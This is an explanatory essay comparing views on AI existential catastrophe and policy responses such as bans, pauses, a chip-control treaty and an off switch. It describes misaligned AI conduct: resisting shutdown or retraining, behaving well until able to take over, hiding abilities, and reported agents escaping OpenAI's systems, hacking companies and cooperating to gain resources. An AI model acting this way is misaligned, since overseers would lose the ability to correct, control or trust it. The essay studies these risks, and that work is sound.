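# The worst outcome from advanced AI: competing views and what each implies for policy

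## What counts as a catastrophe, and the outcomes in dispute

Many researchers, company leaders and officials think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a civilisation-wide disaster. They disagree about how likely such a disaster is and which one to fear most. Some fear that machines will escape human control, while others fear that people might use obedient machines to seize power. Others worry about a slow loss of human influence, a future that continues but wastes most of its value, or a world that permanently rejects the technology. Adopting a framing means treating one of these outcomes as the main one and judging policies against it.

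The same outcome can count as survival under one framing and as a catastrophe under another. One example is humanity never building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) count this as a way to survive. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four "survival stories" in which one is. In two of them, extremely powerful systems never arrive, either because the science proves too hard (technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (cultural plateau). In the other two, such systems do arrive, but either their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment) or people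 can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do (oversight).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies a permanent halt differently. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom lists it alongside human extinction as a form of permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom defines maturity as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Much of the conflict between the two classifications comes from their definitions.

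### Terms for the technology

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and most writers treat it as the step before superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) likewise uses AGI for capabilities comparable to human intelligence and superintelligence for those that surpass it. That definition of superintelligence covers anything from slightly to vastly smarter than humans. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that even an Einstein in every field understates the gap, which Bourgon sees as closer to that between an average human and a mouse or an ant.

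Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, because intelligence may be a bundle of abilities, such as learning, language and creativity, with no single quantity that a machine could have more of. One answer, which they credit to Bostrom, is to imagine a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. They add that the danger may not require superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could come into conflict with humans, and their numbers could make them dangerous.

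Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Its extreme form is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment from misuse, in which a person causes harm with a system that may work exactly as designed. It also has a category called systemic risk, for harms that nobody intends and that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and politics.

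### What makes a catastrophe existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. It differs from other disasters, however large, in being permanent. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. They compare these to the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe.

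Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, for example because a terrorist group uses an obedient AI system to engineer a virus that kills everyone. Permanent stagnation could come from a stable world regime that blocks new technology, including superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Flawed realization means that humanity reaches technological maturity but irreversibly achieves only a small part of the possible value. Bostrom's example is a very wealthy world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, so that arguably nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. Subsequent ruination means that humanity starts well but later events destroy what it has achieved, as when a civilisation with a benevolent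 superintelligence meets a hostile alien one. Bostrom includes this class for completeness, since people today can influence it only by avoiding the other three.

AI takeover fits this scheme awkwardly. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so if AI systems killed every human and built an advanced civilisation of their own, the case would seem to belong under flawed realization, if it counted at all. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves similarly allows that even a takeover by AI without feelings, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if that AI then created large numbers of beings with very good lives. Many readers will find this result strange, but it follows from judging the outcome by how much value the future holds, regardless of who lives in it.

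Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years. Bostrom considers billions of years, a scale on which even a delay of several million years is brief. A pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowing of frontier AI development that is meant to end, is therefore not stagnation in Bostrom's sense. A ban, meaning a prohibition on building superintelligence with no fixed end date, becomes stagnation only if it is permanent. In his notes, Bostrom further qualifies this by counting a civilisation as already mature if it could develop such technologies easily and quickly, whether or not it chooses to.

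Calling the result of a ban on advanced AI an existential catastrophe does not settle whether the ban would be a mistake. Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that never developing advanced AI would be "tragic", but he also grants that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that was otherwise certain. One can establish that stagnation has happened without deciding how bad it is, whereas calling a future "flawed" requires a value judgement.

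Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, offers a simpler division based on lock-in, in which a state of affairs, good or bad, becomes practically impossible to change. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse) and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated the second with a ruined environment that leaves people as foragers forever, and the third with "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. A free and comfortable society that never builds superintelligence does not fit easily into any of these categories, because it has not collapsed and few people would call it a dystopia.

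A person's P(doom), their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, depends on which outcomes they count as one. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They leave out a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts any permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's direction, even amid material prosperity. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore report very different numbers if only one of them counts a comfortable life under AI rule as a catastrophe.

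### Whose lives count

How much worse extinction is than other disasters depends on the ethical question of whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, including those whose existence depends on our choices.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows the difference. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the first war would kill some 7.9 billion, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. On a person-affecting view, the step from peace to the first war looks far larger than the step from the first war to the second. Parfit held that the second step is much larger,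 because it also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom cautiously estimates that loss at 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length or more, assuming at least a billion people live at a time for the billion years the Earth may stay habitable.

A person's ethical theory does not by itself determine their position in the AI debate. Greaves finds it unclear what person-affecting theories imply about extinction, and notes that people who do not consider extinction enormously bad may still think a permanent totalitarian takeover would be. Bostrom points to reasons for avoiding extinction that do not depend on counting future lives, such as loyalty to shared projects in science and culture that earlier generations began.

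### Control, speed and reversibility

The feared outcomes differ most obviously in who ends up in control. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sketch what they call a naive model with three futures: humans and AIs coexist peacefully, humans control AIs, or AIs control humans. The model is useful but omits much of what people fear. "Humans control AIs" covers both an accountable democracy and power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain illegitimate and lasting control. Humans could also lose control without anyone in particular gaining it. In this process, called gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, with no single seizure of power.

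The outcomes also differ in speed. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt large-scale event such as a takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear down institutions and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains the second kind using financial crises. Banks can run down their cash reserves for years before the financial system reaches a tipping point and can no longer absorb shocks. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the more likely routes to a ban, but if a system looks sound until it breaks, there may be no early accident to learn from. Vredenburgh instead proposes monitoring and stress tests like those central banks now run.

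Speed and severity vary independently. As Cappelen and colleagues point out in their reply, a sudden nuclear escalation could leave survivors in lasting poverty, while AI systems might gather power slowly before killing everyone. Gradual disempowerment need not end in collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand over consequential decisions, gradually lose meaningful agency, and end up with no realistic way to take back authority. Delegation alone does not complete this sequence, because people may keep the right and the practical ability to reverse it.

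The remaining question, whether anyone can undo the change, is hard to settle. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. If humanity's potential means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship has not destroyed that potential, because an overthrow could still lead to that future. Greaves takes this as a reason to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. A regime that moves 99% of the probability to terrible futures then qualifies, even if it could be overthrown. By the same test, whether a permanent ban on superintelligence is a catastrophe depends on what would happen without it. Someone who expects superintelligence to go well will see the ban as a huge loss of expected value, while someone who expects it to kill everyone will see a gain.

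### The outcomes side by side

The table matches each outcome with prominent people who stress it and with the policy it most naturally suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have long warned about superintelligence beyond human control. The researcher Tom Davidson works on AI-enabled coups, Jan Kulveit on gradual disempowerment, and the philosopher William MacAskill on futures in which humanity survives but achieves far less than it could. Critics of all these views reject the focus on extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that this focus may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes now.

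The rows are not mutually exclusive, and Bostrom appears in more than one. In the UnHerd interview, he called the feuds between people with different AI worries "completely unnecessary", but policymakers usually have to prioritize one worry over another.

| Outcome | Main holders | Policy it most naturally suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence with harmful goals takes over | Yudkowsky and MIRI; Russell | An internationally agreed ban or long pause; research on alignment and oversight |
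| Humanity never builds superintelligence | Bostrom | Careful development, with no permanent ban |
| People use obedient AI to seize power or cause mass destruction | Davidson (seizure of power) | Limits on who can command the strongest systems; tests for dangerous uses before release |
| Humans gradually lose influence | Kulveit; Kasirzadeh on accumulating risks | Monitoring of institutions; practical means for people to take authority back |
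| Humanity survives but loses most of the future's value | MacAskill; Bostrom on flawed realization | Avoiding early lock-in; attention to the moral status of digital minds |
| Present harms go unaddressed while attention goes to extinction | Richards and colleagues | Rules aimed at the harms AI already causes |

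## Superintelligence built with harmful goals

Yudkowsky and MIRI hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, humans will lose control of it and everyone will die. MIRI's long online essay *The Problem* sets out the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Critics at the AI company Mechanize write, in an essay on unfalsifiable doom, that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for this view.

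### The argument step by step

The argument begins by claiming that AI will not level off at human ability. MIRI's main example is the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without seeing any human games, overtook every human player in three days. Hardware leaves room for similar jumps in other areas. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often multiply an AI system's computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

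MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and never stop working. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI grants that their technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments.

MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would behave as though it had goals. It would keep steering the world towards a particular long-term outcome, as the chess program Stockfish keeps steering a game towards a win whatever its opponent does. It would not need feelings or desires to do this. Companies want AI that can finish large projects, which requires noticing unexpected obstacles and finding ways around them. MIRI considers this ability essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

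Developers use an algorithm to adjust a large neural network until its outputs score well, and they cannot write a goal into it directly. The score depends only on behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Researchers therefore distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing a target that is safe for a powerful system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that target. MIRI sees inner alignment as the more basic obstacle and compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced people who crave sweet and fatty food, a craving that once led them to good nutrition but now leads them to junk food.

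The comparison with evolution supports only part of MIRI's conclusion. It shows that a precise training target does not guarantee a matching goal, but not how large the mismatch will be in AI. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also notice a bad result and change the training, which evolution cannot do.

The danger of a mismatch comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea. More energy, money and computing power help with almost any goal. So does staying switched on, since a system that is off achieves nothing. A system pursuing one goal also has reason to resist retraining towards another, because it would then stop working on the first. None of this requires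 the system to hate humans, and MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a building site.

The last step in this argument is that humanity may get no second try, because the first real test of an alignment method would be on a system able to take over if the method failed. Today developers make models behave by releasing them, finding faults and correcting them, which works only as long as the faults are survivable. Tests on weaker systems may not help much, because a system that cannot take over cannot show whether it would. MIRI compares this to watching a candidate for high office play a board game to learn whether they would abuse power. A misaligned system that understood its position would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

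This step depends heavily on how fast AI improves. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that MIRI's conclusion relies on a very rapid rise to superintelligence, and that three years of work with near-human systems would make the chance of a takeover much harder to assess. Researchers could use those years to study misaligned systems that were capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over. MIRI answers that many of the hardest problems do not appear until a system is dangerous. A Lawfare reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a takeover would succeed, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

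Others doubt that superior intelligence would be enough to win. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that machines could surpass the best humans but argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a coordinated attack across the world would be hard to prepare in secret. MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which it could test and multiply quickly. Kaveh's objection is a strong argument against extinction within a few years. It is weaker against a system that can wait, since people might hand over factories and supply chains if the system made itself useful enough.

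### Carlsmith's more cautious version

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a far lower probability from similar ideas in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The AI systems in the argument need only three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand roughly what gaining power over people would involve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), and does not assume a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant AI. The table gives the six premises, which all concern the period up to 2070. Every probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

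| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
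| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are imprecise, since the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith assigned low and high probabilities to the premises.

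The third and fifth premises account for much of the disagreement with MIRI, whose research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without aggressive government action. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system in use only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, which developers can partly control. On the fifth premise, a trillion dollars of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. Serious accidents might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have avoided human cloning for mainly ethical reasons.

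These corrections could fail if capabilities grew too quickly for governments to respond, or if the most careful developers lost out to competitors. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk. This possibility is close to MIRI's point that there is no second try, so Carlsmith and MIRI differ mostly in how much weight they give it.

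### Why multiplying the premises is disputed

People may be bad at estimating the probabilities in a chain of conditional premises, even though multiplying them is mathematically valid. Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". To give the fifth premise a fair probability, a forecaster has to imagine that alignment has proved hard, companies have released dangerous systems anyway, and the damage already exceeds a trillion dollars. Someone who keeps picturing today's world will choose too low a number. Forecasters may also hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. If they do, adding premises lowers the result whatever the facts are.

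Small biases of this kind add up. If Carlsmith had given each of the first five premises a probability ten percentage points higher, the product would have been 12%. The estimate can also rise with time, since someone who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers gets 9.9%.

AI systems might take power even if one of the premises is false, for example if scientists build them out of curiosity without a strong commercial incentive. The product of the probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

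Carlsmith acknowledges all these problems but defends splitting the argument into premises, because some events require many things to happen, and a single overall guess can hide that. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The check is weak, since Carlsmith already knew the first answer and tried to keep the numbers consistent. The premises are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a trustworthy overall probability.

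### Takeover without extinction

The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument is that humans lose power, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their book's title that everyone would die. Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and Ryan Greenblatt, who all study AI risk, take the possibility of a takeover seriously but think a misaligned AI might spare many people. Their main reason is that a superintelligence able to draw on the resources of the solar system and beyond would give up only a tiny fraction of them by leaving humans enough to live on. Even a very slight concern for humans could then be enough to save them, as could a small expected benefit from keeping them alive for a later bargain.

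Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI does not have to choose between the sun's energy and the Earth's living matter, because it can take both. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a real rival. MIRI adds that an AI could kill people without deciding to, because rapidly multiplying factories could give off enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable within months.

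MIRI also rejects the hope that an AI would keep humans for the sake of trade. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. But once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with working horses and turned many of the horses into glue. After that, MIRI says, horses' survival depended on how much people cared about them.

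Yet horses did not die out, because some people did care about them, so the comparison leaves room for Christiano's view. The replies from Soares and MIRI are convincing for an AI with no concern for humans. An AI with a little concern would still have a reason to stop people from building rivals, but it might manage that without killing them. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether training on human writing and feedback leaves even a weak preference for human survival, and nobody knows how to measure that in a system that does not yet exist.

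The distinction matters most to people with a person-affecting view, who consider a takeover that leaves billions alive far better than extinction. Christiano still supports strong policy measures. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

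### Theory and experience

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to the argument's method of predicting an AI system's behaviour from first principles. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. He is sceptical of such predictions because how a system will generalise from millions of training environments has repeatedly proved mysterious.

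The mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody denied the complications. If laboratory work has taught Amodei why the predictions are likely to fail in humanity's favour, Häggström wants him to explain the reasoning. Häggström also objects to Amodei's claim that the theory predicts AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity, since its defenders need not claim certainty. Amodei has said on a podcast that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its abilities.

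Amodei's objection is strongest against MIRI's confidence. If nobody can predict which goals training produces, it is hard to see how anyone could be more than 90% sure that the result will be lethal. But MIRI warns against assuming even odds when the outcome is unknown, because a person who knows nothing about a lottery ticket should still expect it to lose. It is uncertain how well this comparison fits, since developers train AI on human writing and human ratings, which may make tolerable goals much more likely than a random draw would.

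*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, describes a year in which AI agents went from automating hours of programming to getting out of OpenAI's systems and hacking other companies, with groups of agents cooperating to gain resources and internet access. It presents these events as steps towards the world the book warned about. The episodes fit the prediction that systems given ordinary tasks will seek resources. They are weaker evidence for the final step of the argument, because people survived and investigated them. They also expose a weakness in Carlsmith's hope for correction, which depends on people learning about accidents promptly. According to *One Year Closer*, OpenAI gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and the public learned in August that matters were much worse.

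### An enforced halt, and milder programmes

MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done without destroying humanity. It argues that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because a democracy would lose control of it just as a dictatorship would. MIRI therefore considers regulation by the United States and a few close allies insufficient and wants a worldwide ban.

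Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to show what a halt might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The treaty has no fixed end date, so it is a ban rather than a pause, although it is not intended to last forever. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

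The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal, with exceptions for cases such as narrow medical systems. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup>. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, beginning with GPT-4. The treaty would therefore both freeze progress and stop companies from repeating training runs they had finished years earlier.

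To enforce these limits, states would control the chips. They would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about as large as a well-funded university laboratory's. Inspectors could also watch chip production, because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes.

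Controlling chips would not be enough for long, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less hardware. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence. These restrictions may be its most intrusive part. The precedents MIRI cites include the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies some information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone thinks of it.

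Signatories could respond to attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved, including those of countries outside the treaty. A state could withdraw after 12 months' notice, during which the other signatories could try to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement. Either country could presumably block a finding against itself, so the main check on each would be the threat of action by the other.

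MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this soon. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it calls an earlier version preliminary, admits that its staff are not policy experts, and says the text is meant for a world whose leaders have accepted the danger. It suggests the two countries start with smaller steps, such as tracking AI chips within their borders and telling each other about major training runs.

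Some people who share this fear with less certainty still want equally strict policies. In a *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Mowshowitz thinks their thesis is only probably true but still considers it highly unwise to build superintelligence under anything like current conditions. That is reasonable, because a risk far below 90% can justify great caution when everyone could die. Policy preferences also depend on what people think can be done in time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows development down, and therefore favours measures that could take effect within six to twelve months. Campaigners would press AI companies to slow down or pause voluntarily, or press California to require it. These measures could begin much sooner than a treaty, but they would not bind developers in China.

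Amodei wants to keep building AI under closer supervision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei has set out a five-part plan for American legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These proposals make sense if tests can reveal dangerous goals while there is still time to act. A 90-day wait would achieve little if a misaligned system can pass the tests by behaving well.

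MIRI's proposal for a government "off switch" for frontier AI could appeal to both camps. Governments would track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance how to order a shutdown. MIRI hopes these measures will attract wider support than a ban because they would also help with smaller accidents. Someone with Carlsmith's probabilities could support building the switch but wait to use it until the evidence of danger grew stronger. MIRI would use it as soon as it existed, because it doubts that clear evidence will arrive before the point of no return.

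## Superintelligence never built

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, yet its leaders agree with Bostrom that never building it would be terrible. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote in 2022 that its leadership would see a future without AGI as "the worst catastrophe in history", one that loses nearly all of the future's value. Mowshowitz (2023) quotes this in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* and cannot think of anyone who explicitly denies that never building AGI would be tragic. People disagree about how likely such a future is and how much danger to accept to avoid it.

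Bostrom takes the possibility that superintelligence is never built more seriously than most. In the UnHerd interview, he described superintelligence as a portal and said that "all the paths to really great futures" lead through it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

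### What humanity would lose

On an impersonal view, the largest loss from never building superintelligence is the future humanity could have had. A civilisation without superintelligence would probably never reach technological maturity, though how much value it would forgo is uncertain. Narrower AI might bring many of the medical and material benefits, so society could still become far richer and healthier than it is today.

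This loss depends almost entirely on the halt being permanent. Bostrom argued two decades ago that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett finds that argument weak, partly because it assumes that people would build an equally valuable civilisation after the delay. He reasons that if human values are so fragile that AI might fail to preserve them, they could also be lost through thousands of years of cultural and biological change.

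Even a temporary halt could mean death for many people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If so, each year of delay means deaths that an earlier success would have prevented. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. But these deaths alone would not make a halt an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, since people have always died of disease and old age and humanity has carried on.

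In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people its builders hoped to save. They think sick people have better odds with ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools and brain preservation, which would store a dead person's brain until medicine could revive the person. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. The argument is strong if superintelligence is very likely to be lethal. It is weaker if the risk is much lower, because nobody has revived a preserved brain and narrow tools may take decades to do what Bostrom hopes for.

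The third loss is protection from other dangers. An aligned superintelligence could help states avoid war, counter engineered diseases and predict the consequences of large decisions. Without one, even a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other technologies would add up to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over a thousand. That rate is only an illustration, and Bostrom expects the real one to rise as new technologies appear. Stopping just short of AGI might be especially bad. Bostrom warns that near-AGI systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons or run swarms of autonomous drones, and a world that stopped there would face those dangers without a superintelligence to manage them.

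### Reasons to build it now

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the most urgent conclusion. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and thinks humanity may never get a better opportunity than now. The reasoning is mostly economic. In this account, AI progress is driven by Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and by rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market confidence, which is easily shaken. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest decline and only the slow improvement of chips still drives progress.

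Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, arrive at a similar policy through different reasoning. Their best-known spokesman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, argued in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths, and likened preventing life-saving AI to murder. He shares Bostrom's concern about deaths, but dismisses as a category error the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone. Someone who thinks that danger is imaginary has nothing to weigh against the benefits and no reason to slow down at the end, whereas Bostrom expects the transition to be dangerous and wants people to take care over it.

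Bostrom's supporters and critics sometimes blur this difference. After the UnHerd interview, a widely shared post described him as regretting his work on AI risk and now worrying that fear would crush the technology. Mowshowitz calls this highly misleading. Bostrom did express some regret, but about four-fifths of the interview was about the dangers of AI, and he said people should still be slightly more worried than they were. He feared that concern would keep growing past the right level.

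### How a pause might never end

In 2023, Barnett put the chance of an "indefinite pause" at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market and have no predictable end date. Many such restrictions would eventually end, so the figure is not an estimate of permanent stagnation, which he considers possible but not particularly plausible. The same year, Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity never builds AGI at between 1% and 10%, assuming that it is not too difficult technically and that civilisation survives the next few decades.

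A pause could become permanent through stigma. Bostrom told UnHerd that AI might become so disreputable that nobody could say anything positive about it. Governments could then use existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship to lock that attitude in, producing what he called a "permafrost". He thought this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier, because public and official attitudes had changed so quickly. Mowshowitz doubts that any such attitude would last, because he is sceptical that cultures stay on one path for very long periods. History has few examples of a belief that every society held for centuries, but past societies did not have AI-powered censorship.

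A global ban could also become permanent, because no country would be left to continue developing the technology and eventually show that it is useful, as others can when only one country bans it. Barnett imagines a world government that lasts so long that its citizens come to see technological standstill as natural and desirable. Such a regime would need to be very intrusive, which is a separate harm, and it would have to survive for centuries without a war, a revolution or a change of policy.

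Superintelligence could be postponed repeatedly even without a tyranny. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people could think "not today" and choose another. This could happen even if every decision were sensible. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few decades for safer AI. After those decades, a new group with the same reasons will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

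Postponement could also continue if the law required companies to prove that an AI system was not hiding its intentions, which Barnett doubts they could do within decades. Meanwhile, other groups, such as workers who expected AI to take their jobs, might acquire an interest in keeping the ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, so lifting it could cause a sudden leap in capability, which would give cautious governments another reason to keep it.

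That last point conflicts with the fear of an AI winter. Barnett expects progress to rebound too fast after a pause, while wolajacy expects no rebound. Investment probably would fall if governments banned the next generation of models, but existing models would still earn money. Cheaper computing would also reduce the investment needed to start again. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, which makes the same calculation 10 to 30 times cheaper after a decade. Funding also recovered after the AI winters that began in the 1970s and late 1980s. The essay gives good reason to expect a pause to last longer than its supporters planned, but much less reason to expect it to last forever.

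### Who pauses, and how it ends

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends greatly on who imposes it. In the first of three cases Bostrom compares, the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to do extra safety work. This pause needs no new regulator and is unlikely to lead anyone to abandon superintelligence. But it ends when a competitor catches up, so it may be very short. Bostrom finds it unclear which company is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months.

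In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a unilateral pause meant to get competitors to join. A company would stop training more capable models, define the pause in its own terms and move its staff to alignment research and products. If nobody followed, it would resume training. It would keep most of its business and expertise during the pause, so it would still have the investors and researchers it needed to restart.

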